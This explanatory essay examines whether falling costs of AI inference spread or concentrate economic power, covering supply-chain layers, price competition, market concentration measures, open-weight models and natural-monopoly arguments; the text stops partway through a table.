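# Will Near-Zero Marginal Cost of Machine Cognition Disperse or Concentrate Economic Power?

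## What cheap machine cognition is and what counts as economic power

Machine cognition is the reasoning, writing, coding and similar mental work that an AI model performs and that firms sell as a service or use themselves. Sellers price much of it by the token, a small piece of text that models read or write. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) shows that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020. Google reported in 2026 that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) puts the world total at roughly 5 to 7 quadrillion.

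Economists disagree about who gains power when mental work becomes this cheap, partly because the industry's costs both lower prices and drive sellers out, and partly because they measure power in different places.

### The layers of the industry

Suppose a law firm subscribes to a program that checks contracts. The company behind the program pays a model maker for every token the program uses. The model maker rents machines in a data centre, whose owner bought the chips from Nvidia, the American designer of most AI chips. Each payment takes place in a different market, with its own number of sellers and profits.

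Gambacorta and Shreeti, in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, divide the industry into five layers. The first is specialised chips. The second is cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which put the chips into data centres and rent out the computing power, known as compute. The third is training data, which includes text, images, audio and video, some of it public and some private. The fourth is the models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others produce using compute and data. The fifth is the applications built on those models, such as ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which people and firms use.

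The number of sellers varies widely between these layers, so whether AI is a concentrated industry depends on which layer is meant. Gambacorta and Shreeti put Nvidia's share of its market in 2025 at over 90%, with a gross margin above 70%, and the three big cloud companies' share of theirs at nearly three-quarters. They counted more than 300 models, though a handful of firms made the leading ones.

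Firms also work across layers. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) reports that the large listed American AI firms were each active in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and in three to four by the early 2020s. Alphabet, Google's parent, designs chips, runs a cloud business, builds models and sells applications. OpenAI and Anthropic were at the frontier of model development but had little to sell in chips or cloud services, and were trying to build capacity there through partnerships. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network instead of layers. It uses public documents to trace the dealings of about 9,700 organisations, and finds firms that supply a partner in one deal and depend on the same partner in another. It calls one firm "upstream" of another if the first provides something the second needs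 for its AI work.

### Training, adapting and running a model

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a model maker's costs into pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. Pre-training creates the general model from a very large body of data; the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. Fine-tuning adapts the general model to a particular use. A hospital group might fine-tune a model on its own treatment records for far less than the original training cost, but it would have to pay again for each new use. Inference is running the finished model to produce an answer, and it adds a cost with every request because every token uses chip time and electricity.

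Economists call the first two fixed costs: they do not depend on how much the firm sells. They are also largely sunk, since a firm that leaves the market cannot get the money back. Inference is the main part of marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit once everything needed to produce at all is in place. Average cost spreads the fixed cost over all units sold and adds the marginal cost:

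average cost = fixed cost ÷ quantity + marginal cost

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $0.50 per million tokens to run. If its maker sells 100 trillion tokens, training adds $10 per million tokens, and the average cost is $10.50 per million. If it sells 1,000 trillion, training adds $1 and the average cost falls to $1.50. The marginal cost is $0.50 per million tokens in both cases.

Volumes this large are now realistic. At its 2026 rate, Google processes 100 trillion tokens in about a day. OpenRouter, a marketplace where buyers reach hundreds of competing models through one connection, grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). But Google's total covers many models, and average cost depends on how many tokens a single model sells before customers move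 to a better one, which may happen soon.

High fixed costs and low marginal costs are familiar from older information industries. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, observed at the start of the century that the textbook assumption of a fixed cost and zero marginal cost rarely fits physical products but is normal for information goods. He described computer chips as similar, since a plant costs several billion dollars and one more chip costs a few dollars. Machine cognition falls somewhere between chips and software. One more copy of a word processor costs its maker practically nothing, but one more answer from a model takes time on a machine that could have been used for something else.

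Marginal cost also depends on whether a company rents or owns its compute. A model maker that rents compute by the hour pays for every extra token. A company that owns its data centre and has idle machines has already paid for the chips, so an extra token costs it little more than the electricity, and it can cut prices further than the renter in a price war.

### What happens when sellers compete on price

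Now suppose two firms each spend $1 billion training models that customers cannot tell apart, and each model costs $0.50 per million tokens to run. Both firms charge $3. If one drops to $2.90, it takes every customer, so the other goes to $2.80, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches $0.50. A seller that went lower would lose money on each token, while at any higher price a rival could take the whole market by charging slightly less. Surprisingly, two sellers are enough to bring the price down to marginal cost. This is called Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883.

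Buyers benefit greatly from this, but a price of $0.50 covers only the running cost, so neither firm recovers its $1 billion.

A firm that foresees this will hesitate to train the second model. If it trains one anyway, it loses money for a while and then sells out or gives up, after which the survivor can raise its price. So the cost structure that produces very low prices while several firms compete is also a reason they may not keep competing. Having fewer sellers also lowers the average cost, even if no firm behaves badly. One firm selling 1,000 trillion tokens has an average cost of $1.50, while two firms selling 500 trillion each have an average cost of $2.50, because both have to pay for training.

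One can work out roughly how many sellers a market has room for. All of them together earn the margin (price minus marginal cost) on everything sold, and out of this each must pay for its own training:

number of sellers ≤ (price − marginal cost) × quantity ÷ fixed cost

At a price of $2.50 and sales of 1,000 trillion tokens, the margins add up to $2 billion, enough to support two firms. If sales grow fivefold at the same price, the market can support ten. If the cost of training a competitive model also rises fivefold, it can again support only two. If competition brings the price close to $0.50, it can't support any, however large it is. Much of the argument about the future of AI is about whether prices, sales or training costs will change fastest.

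Bertrand's result requires identical products, sellers who can each serve the whole market, and buyers who know all the prices and can switch easily. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, come closest to meeting these conditions. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) explains that many hosting companies offer the same model, so they compete mainly on speed and price, and the price tends towards the cost of the compute. The paper also found that closed models, which only their makers and the makers' partners can offer, had on average 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue on OpenRouter, despite costing about six times as much.

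Buyers evidently do not regard all models as the same product. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that no single model led across all uses, so a seller whose model is better at, say, programming can charge programmers more than marginal cost. Korinek and Vipra, however, thought the leading laboratories' pricing in late 2024 was close to Bertrand competition. Each description can be true of different parts of the market, or of the same part at different times. The theory alone does not settle whether cheap cognition leads to many sellers or few.

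### Three measures of economic power

Economic power is the ability to set terms for others. Nobody can observe it directly, and economists look for it in three places.

The first is the market for a particular product, where they ask how large a share each seller has and how far its price exceeds its marginal cost (the markup). They usually summarize the shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares and so gives big firms extra weight. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of a market in which four firms have shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, so the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. If one of the two leaders bought one of the smaller firms, the shares would be 50, 30 and 20% and the index would rise to 3,800. The index is 10,000 when a single firm has the whole market and close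 to zero when there are many tiny firms. The American competition authorities call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that.

Du calculated that the HHI of the market for model inference fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly equivalent to going from two equal firms to five. He calls the later figure "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the U.S. Department of Justice's 2010 guidelines, where the upper limit for that category was 2,500. Under the current guidelines, the market is still highly concentrated. Du also lacked sales volumes, so he had to estimate market shares from indirect evidence. OpenRouter has records of actual purchases, but Borri and colleagues estimate that it handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, and they think software developers are probably overrepresented among its customers.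 Market shares also depend on the unit of measurement. In Nagle and Yue's count, closed models accounted for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens but over 95% of the spending. A claim that concentration is falling is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose purchases were counted and whether they were measured in tokens or dollars.

A high markup is also weak evidence of economic power in an industry with large fixed costs, since even a firm without much power would be expected to charge one. In the example above, a firm that sells 1,000 trillion tokens at $1.50 charges three times its marginal cost but makes no profit, because the whole markup pays for training. A markup that stays high after the fixed costs are covered is a better sign of power.

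A second source of economic power is control of an input that others need. A firm that controls such an input can decide who makes the final product and on what terms, even if it has no share in that product. Cen and colleagues list compute, data and access to models among the scarce inputs that create this kind of dependence. The owner can use this power without charging a high price, by favouring its own applications or making a customer wait.

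The third measure, the share of income and wealth that a group ends up with, is the broadest and probably the one that matters to most people in the end. Frost and colleagues found that the largest listed AI firms made up 30 to 40% of the American stock market's value, excluding financial companies, at the end of 2025, but only 11% of listed companies' revenue a year earlier. Investors were evidently paying for profits they expected later. The figures include these firms' other businesses, such as Apple's phones, so they overstate how much of this wealth comes from AI. The third measure also covers how income across the economy is divided between wages and profits, which data on AI firms alone can't show.

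The measures can easily move in opposite directions. For example, a single model maker might sell 1,000 trillion tokens a year at $3 per million and pay $0.50 per million to the only owner of suitable chips. The model maker takes in $3 billion and keeps $2.5 billion before training costs. Then four rivals enter the market. The price falls to $1, sales rise to 5,000 trillion tokens, and the chip owner raises its charge to $0.90 because five customers are now bidding for the same machines. The HHI among model makers drops from 10,000 to 2,000, and their markup nearly vanishes. But the chip owner now receives $4.5 billion of the $5 billion that users spend, nine times what it received before, and the five model makers share the remaining $0.5 billion.

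Economic power has spread by the first measure, applied to models, but has become concentrated in one firm by the second. The third, wages as a share of income, depends on how buyers use the tokens. If insurance companies use them in place of claims clerks, that share may fall even though tokens and insurance have both become cheaper and their markets more competitive.

### The views in dispute

There are three main views about the sellers of machine cognition. The first is that cheap cognition spreads power, because rival models become interchangeable and their makers have to pass the savings on to everyone else. The second is that it concentrates power in the firms that make the models, because only a few can afford to train frontier models and those few will eventually be able to charge for them. The third is that power moves to whatever stays scarce when cognition is plentiful, which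 might be chips, electricity, private data or established customer relationships.

Which users gain from cheap machine cognition is a separate question from whether its sellers profit. Even if competition eliminated all profit for model makers and chip owners, someone would still benefit from the cheap work. The gains could go to small firms, which can now afford the legal and programming help their larger rivals always had, or to the larger rivals, which have more work to hand over and more customers to sell the results to. Within either kind of firm, the gains could go to workers if the tools make their labor more valuable, or to owners if the tools do the work instead.

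## The case that cheap cognition spreads power

People who expect cheap cognition to spread power usually rely on four claims. Competition pushes the price of a given capability towards its marginal cost, so users keep most of the benefit. Knowledge of how to build models leaks, so nobody can hold a lead. Small firms and individuals gain expertise that only large organisations could afford before. And access is widespread, as it became with personal computers and phones.

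### Rifkin's general argument

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on economics and technology, made the general case in his book *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014). He argued that competing firms adopt new technology to cut their marginal costs, lower their prices and win customers, and he thought this process was reaching an end point. When one more copy of a song or a lesson costs almost nothing, competition makes it almost free and the profit disappears. In *The Rise of Anti-Capitalism* (2014), he dated the first sign of this to 1999, when the music service Napster let millions of people share songs without paying. He expected energy, manufacturing and education to follow.

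On this account, power spreads because people start producing for themselves and sharing the results through what Rifkin calls the Collaborative Commons, the many self-managed groups outside both the market and the state. *The End of the Capitalist Era, and What Comes Next* (Rifkin, 2014) forecast that by 2050 the commons would probably be the main organiser of economic life in most of the world. Capitalist firms would survive at the edges, mostly by bundling network services.

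Low marginal cost does not disperse power by itself. Rifkin told the British magazine Prospect that some technologies concentrate power at the top, pointing to the twentieth century's centralised electricity and telephone networks. He expected the new infrastructure to spread power because millions of people would own parts of it, such as solar panels. An AI data centre looks more like a power station than a solar panel, so his argument applies to machine cognition only if the models, or the machines that run them, can also end up in many hands.

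### The "no moat" memo and what followed

A memo that circulated inside Google in April 2023 gave an early reason to think they could. The research firm SemiAnalysis published it in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Investors use "moat" to mean a lasting advantage over competitors. Fortune (2023) named the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer.

That February, Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers, and someone soon leaked its weights, the trained parameters, to the public. By mid-April people were running versions of it on phones and laptops. They could also improve it through low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a correction up to several thousand times smaller. One such update cost about $100. When researchers at Berkeley compared their $100 model, Koala, with ChatGPT, people preferred Koala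 or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce" and that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists its price at about one twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged. Taboga also estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23% of the tokens on OpenRouter between January 2025 and July 2026. But use of those closed models grew almost fortyfold over the same period, and Activant Capital, an investment firm, found in 2026 that revenue was concentrating in closed models even as open ones led in volume.

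Sernau also misjudged where open models would come from. He gave much of the credit to ordinary people with laptops, but most of their variants started from a model that Meta had paid to train. As Taboga points out, the later open-weight models came from companies that spent heavily on training and published the results for strategic reasons. Sernau himself named Meta as the one clear winner, because it could build everyone's free improvements into its own products, and he advised Google to seek a similar position by publishing small models. He was explaining how a large company could keep its influence once models were free, which is different from predicting that power would spread.

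### The 2026 restatement

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) expects the market for foundation models to resemble the electricity grid, with several suppliers, prices close to cost and most of the value going to users. A foundation model is a large general model that firms adapt to many uses. Grogan dates its era to roughly 2020–2025, when investors believed that enormous training runs would protect the few companies able to afford them from competition. He estimates that the cost of a run rose from $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025, while each increase gave a smaller advantage over free alternatives. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 and got a better model by doing more in the later stages of training. Grogan argues that if capability no longer depends on the size of the pre-training run,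 being able to pay for a huge one doesn't protect a company from competitors.

His main evidence is DeepSeek's reported training cost of under $6 million. He compares it with the $5–10 billion per run that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had projected for 2025–26, and calls this a thousandfold gap. The comparison overstates the saving because it sets a reported cost against a forecast. Taboga cites compute estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1, which make DeepSeek's run some 13 to 30 times cheaper. DeepSeek's figure also excludes earlier research and experiments. Even a thirtyfold saving would allow many more competitors to enter, but they would still need millions of dollars and a skilled laboratory.

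### Prices fall and users keep the difference

Suppose that checking a contract is worth $100 to a small importer and uses $1 of compute. A seller without rivals could charge nearly $100 and keep almost all the benefit. If several sellers offered equally good models, the price would fall towards $1 and the importer would keep up to $99. Open weights strengthen this effect because rival hosts can sell the same model. Some customers switch models to save money. Lindy, a startup, reportedly saved several million dollars by switching all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek.

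This claim applies to a given level of capability. The price of the best available model can stay high while last year's standard becomes cheap, so users with ordinary needs gain more from competition than users who need the most capable models. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. That was about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but two to three times the price of GLM-5.2, a slightly weaker open-weight model.

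As with Bertrand competition, a price of $1 leaves nothing for training. DeLong and Summers raised the same problem about computing and other information industries in *The "New Economy"* in 2001. Governments could cover the shortfall with subsidies, but they feared that this would replace enterprise with bureaucracy. They saw temporary monopoly profits as the reward that private firms need to innovate. If they are right, the more completely competition passes savings on to users, the fewer new models there will be.

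Rifkin knew this argument and replied that millions of people already make software, entertainment and teaching materials together without expecting to recover their up-front costs. That answer is reasonable for goods made mainly from people's time, but much weaker for a training run, which needs a lot of expensive hardware. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes splitting training into pieces that consumer machines can handle, so that networks of small contributors could train capable models. If this worked at the frontier, Rifkin's answer would apply to models too, but so far companies have trained the open-weight models that compete there.

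A reviewer of Rifkin's book for the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, gives a better reply by pointing out that publishers, airlines and film studios have long made profits on goods with high fixed costs and low marginal ones. The reviewer cites a dispute between the economists Harold Hotelling and Ronald Coase over who should pay for a bridge. Hotelling thought that competition would bring the toll down to marginal cost and that the government would have to cover the rest. Coase expected firms to find other ways of charging, and the reviewer suggests a monthly or yearly fee for regular users on top of the toll. AI subscriptions work in much the same way.

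Under this reply, training can be funded, but part of the original claim is lost because users now pay something closer to average cost. They may still keep most of the benefit. An importer who pays $5 for the contract check is $95 better off. But the price will stay that low only if enough rivals survive. DeLong and Summers were optimistic about this. They wrote that barriers to entry in high technology were proving "remarkably hard to create" and expected new monopolies to be short-lived, as Polaroid's was in instant photography once digital cameras arrived.

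### Know-how leaks

Researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. Sernau thought this happened so regularly that Google should assume its rivals knew everything it knew. Papers also spread methods. Grogan observes that DeepSeek's main savings came from techniques described in public technical reports, such as a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters at each step. Published weights give others the trained model itself, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists lower barriers to entry among their benefits.

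A competitor can also put millions of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, which is known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an accusation that remains contested. Taboga doubts that distillation can copy everything. Suppose a copy has a small chance ε of departing from the original's course at each step of a task. Over T steps, the chance of at least one departure is

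1 − (1 − ε)^T

If ε is 1%, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% for a task of ten steps and 87% for one of 200. After a departure, the copy faces a situation it has no examples of, whereas the original learned by trial and error how to recover. Distillation should therefore work better for short answers than for long projects. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. Either copying works better than the theory suggests or Moonshot gave K3 this ability in some other way.

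A more serious problem is that a company can stay ahead even if everything it knows eventually leaks. If rivals need six months to match a laboratory's model, and the laboratory has released a better one by then, customers who want the best model will keep buying from that laboratory. The best reply is that such a lead may be too short to recover the cost of training. Suppose each new model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month above running costs while it is ahead. If rivals catch up after three months and push prices down to running costs, the laboratory loses $400 million on every model, despite always being first. If they take a year, it makes $1.4 billion. So leaks alone don't show that power will spread, because the outcome also depends on how long the lead lasts and how much customers will pay for it.

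Customers also buy more than a set of weights. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked the capacity to serve more customers. Shares of two other Chinese laboratories, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17% around the release, while Alphabet lost 6.5% and futures linked to OpenAI lost 5%. Taboga suggests that companies with little besides a model are the most exposed when a rival matches it, though he warns that other news also moved markets on those days. Companies can also stop publishing the weights of new models, although they can't recall the ones they have already released.

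### Expertise stops being an advantage of size

Large firms can spread the cost of an expert over more sales. Suppose a market analyst costs $100,000 a year. That is $1 an order for a retailer with 100,000 orders and $100 an order for a shop with 1,000, so the shop doesn't hire one. If a model does the same work for $1,000 a year, the cost is one cent an order for the retailer and $1 for the shop. The retailer's advantage shrinks from $99 an order to 99 cents. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb likewise expects AI to give individuals abilities once reserved for large organisations.

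But the retailer can buy the same analysis, so it gives neither firm an advantage, and they have to compete on what they don't share. Grogan himself says that value will move to private data, established workflows and trust, and gives the example of a healthcare system with thirty years of patient records. Small and new firms rarely have such things. His historical examples also fit poorly with the view that power spreads. He cites Andrew Carnegie's steel business and Standard Oil, which both depended on the railways, to show that the users of infrastructure gain more than its builders. But Standard Oil negotiated better freight rates than its rivals and used them to drive those rivals out, so the gains went to one very large user.

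A defender can accept that no firm gains an edge and still argue that customers benefit. Rivlin, in her commentary on *The "New Economy"*, thought a few large firms might dominate the production of information technology while the industries that used it, which make up most of the economy, became more competitive. If the shop and the retailer both get better analysis and neither can charge more for it, their customers pay less. This argument doesn't require a small firm to overtake a large one, but it does require an industry that already has enough competitors. Where one firm controls the warehouses or the customer data, cheap analysis may just add to its profits.

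### Wide access and its limits

ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*. People could use it on a phone they already had. Computers and phones themselves took much longer to spread because each user had to buy one.

Unlike a phone's owner, though, the user of a closed model depends on a supplier that can change the price or withdraw the service. Even the American government has had trouble with this dependence. In early 2026, as Grogan recounts, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using the models. Grogan concludes that governments will want open weights, which no supplier can take away. A small business has the same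 reason to want them, and it has far less power to bargain with the supplier of a closed model.

Running the weights has become harder, however. Compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA takes up 6.5 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 1,400 gigabytes. Companies still publish small models for ordinary computers, but few users can run a model near the frontier themselves. For most people, independence from the model's maker means choosing among hosting companies. This choice protects them well if there are many hosts, but less well if those hosts all rely on the same few chip suppliers.

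### What would count against this view

All three views of the market are compatible with falling token prices, so falling prices would not settle the question. The case that cheap cognition spreads power would be weaker if the price of a fixed level of capability stayed far above the cost of compute for years after the developer had recovered its training costs. It would also be weaker if the gap between closed and open-weight models grew, or if the main publishers of open weights stopped releasing them. The same is true if large firms steadily gained market share in the industries that used AI most, or if a supplier raised its prices sharply or cut off some customers and the rest stayed because they had no alternative.

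Some forecasts sound like tests of this view but are weak ones. *Dream machine* (2026) predicts that by 2031 the dominance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will have given way to a market with several major model families, some of them government-funded, and that this market will resemble the cloud market of 2024. But three companies held nearly three-quarters of the cloud market. Even if they split that share equally, it would bring the HHI to roughly 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market, so the forecast could come true without power having spread very far.

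## The case that it concentrates power in the firms that make models

People who expect cheap cognition to concentrate power start from the same costs as those who expect it to disperse power. Korinek and Vipra give the fullest version of this argument. They argue that rising training costs push the market toward one or a few sellers, which then gain influence over other industries.

### From training costs to a dominant firm

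The argument starts with training becoming more expensive. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, let laboratories predict roughly what a larger run would achieve. This made the spending easier to justify. By the estimates Korinek and Vipra cite, spending on compute for leading models roughly tripled every year for about fifteen years. At that rate, the $130 million run of 2023 would be followed by a $1.2 billion run in 2025 and a $12 billion run in 2027. They expected growth to slow eventually, since no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy forever. It may have slowed already, since Grogan estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 in 2025 at only about $500 million.

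The need to hire skilled researchers adds to the cost of entry. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a new laboratory has to pay them extra to leave the leading firms.

Second, running a finished model costs little compared with training it, so the average cost falls as sales grow. Third, the same model can correct prose, plan a holiday, find errors in code and give health advice. If a model costs $1 billion to train and sells equally well in ten industries, its maker has to recover $100 million from each. A rival that spends as much on a model for only one of those industries has to recover the whole $1 billion there.

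Fourth, the market may tip, meaning an early lead grows until one firm has most of the customers. Korinek and Vipra point out that fierce competition can come first. Many digital platforms lost money for years before most of them failed and the survivors began earning monopoly profits.

Only some of what tipped those markets applies to AI. A ChatGPT user gains little when a stranger joins, so network effects are weak. Users' conversations provide some training data but are not the main source of improvement. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that such data can even favour a firm that is behind, if each extra batch is worth much less than the last. But habit does keep customers with a supplier.

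AI also has a feedback loop that older platforms lacked. Laboratories use their own models for programming and research, so the laboratory with the best model may build its next model faster. Google said in 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, a small lead could widen with each new model until nobody else can catch up.

The last step is vertical integration, where one company controls several layers of the supply chain. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing its own models, which gave it a way to hurt a competitor. Model makers can also favour some customers, as OpenAI did when it gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley access to GPT-4 before their competitors. But integration can also lower prices, because a combined firm adds one markup instead of two.

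### The market in 2024

The market that Korinek and Vipra themselves described in November 2024 hardly looked about to tip. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. Ratings based on users' blind choices implied that people would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's 55% of the time, and to fourth-placed Anthropic's 58% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under twenty months, and observers thought that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs.

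Elon Musk's company xAI had also reached third place only 17 months after he founded it. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". Few people can spend that much, and Musk also owned a social network whose data xAI could use.

Revenue was much more concentrated than capability. OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. But Korinek and Vipra became more cautious as competition grew. Their spring 2024 draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, forecast that the market for the most capable models "will have a tendency towards concentration". In the abstract of the November version, they wrote that economies of scale and scope "may create" such a tendency. They still considered it unclear whether training costs or the profits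 from a better model would grow faster.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The legal scholar Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, argued before the release of ChatGPT that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, this means that

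C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

AI models fit this definition, because a second firm would have to pay for training again, however large the market. Narechania added that the first firm in a market gets fresh data from its customers before anyone else. He thought lawmakers had neglected the long tradition of regulating natural monopolies. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman extended the concern to the other layers of the industry.

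Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, offer several replies, including an analogy with a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory reaches full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm can. The analogy applies to data centres but not very well to models, because a laboratory that runs out of machines can copy its existing model onto new ones, whereas a new competitor has to train a model first.

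Their better reply is that training costs are small compared with the market. They put the training of GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, OpenAI's annual running costs at around $5 billion and its 2025 revenue at over $13 billion. Narechania had conceded that developing software costs little compared with building a power plant and a grid, so duplicating it wastes less. But the $13 billion depends on the prices OpenAI can charge, and price competition could eliminate the margin that pays for training. The figures also leave out the cost of research and failed experiments. They show that entering the market can be attractive at present prices, but not that the market has room for many sellers.

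### What a dominant model maker could take from its users

Forecasts of large productivity gains usually assume that powerful AI will be affordable and widely available, as the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) points out. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines what happens if it isn't. In its model, a country buys AI from a single foreign supplier. Some industries can use it to replace their less skilled workers, who then have to find jobs in the rest of the economy. The supplier can charge each firm both a fee per use and a fixed fee for access.

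Suppose an insurer spends $10 in wages on each claim, and AI would reduce this to $2 of a skilled employee's time. The AI supplier can charge nearly $8 per claim before the insurer would prefer its old staff. At that price, the insurer gains little and its customers' prices barely fall. As other insurers adopt AI, the dismissed clerks compete for other jobs and their wages fall. If handling a claim the old way now costs $9, the most the supplier can charge drops to $7. In this model, the low wages of the workers AI has displaced limit its price.

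The access fee reduces the number of firms that use AI. If an industry's firms together earn $2 million above their running costs, and each has fixed costs of $100,000, the industry can support 20 firms. An access fee of $100,000 per firm cuts that to ten, leaving customers with fewer products to choose from. A government that caps one of the supplier's fees may achieve little, because the supplier can raise the other.

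Cheap AI can reduce the wages of the workers it displaces. If the supplier later raises its price, those workers usually don't get their old jobs back, but they do pay more for what they buy. Athey and Scott Morton assume a monopoly and don't explain how one would arise. They also assume that its profits leave the country, so the losses would be smaller where those profits were taxed or widely shared.

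A model maker that also sells applications can harm its customers without raising its price. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) treats an application's quality as a weighted average of the service it gets from the model and the developer's own work. If the model counts for 60% and both applications get perfect service, a rival developer whose own work scores 0.9 gets 0.96 overall, while the model maker, whose own work scores 0.7, gets 0.88. If the model maker then slows the rival's service until that service scores 0.7, the rival's total falls to 0.78, and the model maker's application looks better even though the rival's own work is better. The model maker has more incentive to do this when applications are more profitable, and less when it earns more from selling access.

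More competition among applications would not necessarily weaken the model maker either. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models firms that fine-tune a supplier's model and then compete with each other. When they compete harder on quality, the supplier's profit always rises. Harder competition on price can reduce it, because the firms then do less fine-tuning.

### Why a larger market may not have room for more sellers

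Even if one seller would be cheapest, it doesn't follow that the others will fail. Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, worked out when they will. They consider products that differ only in quality, so that everyone would choose the best one if all had the same price. A buyer with income Y who pays p for a product of quality u gets a benefit of

u × (Y − p)

Richer buyers are therefore willing to pay more for quality. Incomes range from a to b, and c(u) is the cost of supplying one more unit at quality u.

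If all buyers would rank the products in the same strict order when each is priced at exactly this unit cost, only a limited number of firms can have customers at prices above it. The limit depends on incomes and tastes, and neither a larger population nor cheaper entry raises it. Shaked and Sutton call such a market a natural oligopoly.

The exact condition uses the quantity

t(u) = c(u) + u × c′(u)

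where c′(u) is how fast the unit cost rises with quality. If every quality were available at cost, a buyer with income t(u) would gain nothing from a very small move up or down from u. The condition is that no such buyer is in the market: for every quality, t(u) must lie outside the range from a to b, or that buyer must prefer buying nothing to buying u. Shaked and Sutton prove that this is both necessary and sufficient for the number of sellers to have a limit. When running costs are zero, t(u) is zero as well, so the condition holds as long as even the poorest buyer has some income. They thought it was likely to hold wherever firms improve quality mainly through research and other fixed costs. Training a model is a cost of this kind.

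In a simple example, two models cost nothing to run, and a thousand businesses each want one subscription. All of them would use the weaker model if it were cheap enough, but the stronger one is worth between $30 and $50 a month more to them, with the businesses spread evenly over that range. Even if the weaker model's maker cuts its price to zero, the stronger model's maker can charge $30 and keep every customer, earning $30,000 a month and leaving the free model with no users. At $31 it would lose 50 customers and earn $29,450, so it stays at $30.

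This happens because the highest valuation is less than twice the lowest. If valuations ranged from $10 to $50, the stronger model's maker would earn more by charging a higher price and losing the least interested customers. Prices would settle at $30 for the stronger model and $10 for the weaker one, which would keep a quarter of the market. With zero running costs, Shaked and Sutton's equations imply that the market has room for at most two sellers if the highest valuation is less than four times the lowest, and at most three if it is less than eight times the lowest. A thousandfold difference allows at most ten.

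Suppose again that the range is $30 to $50, but that the stronger model costs more to run while the weaker one still costs nothing.

| Monthly cost of running the stronger model | Price of the stronger model | Price of the weaker model | Weaker model's share of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | $0 | 0% |
| $25 | $40 | $5 | 25% |
| $40 | $50 | $10 | 50% |

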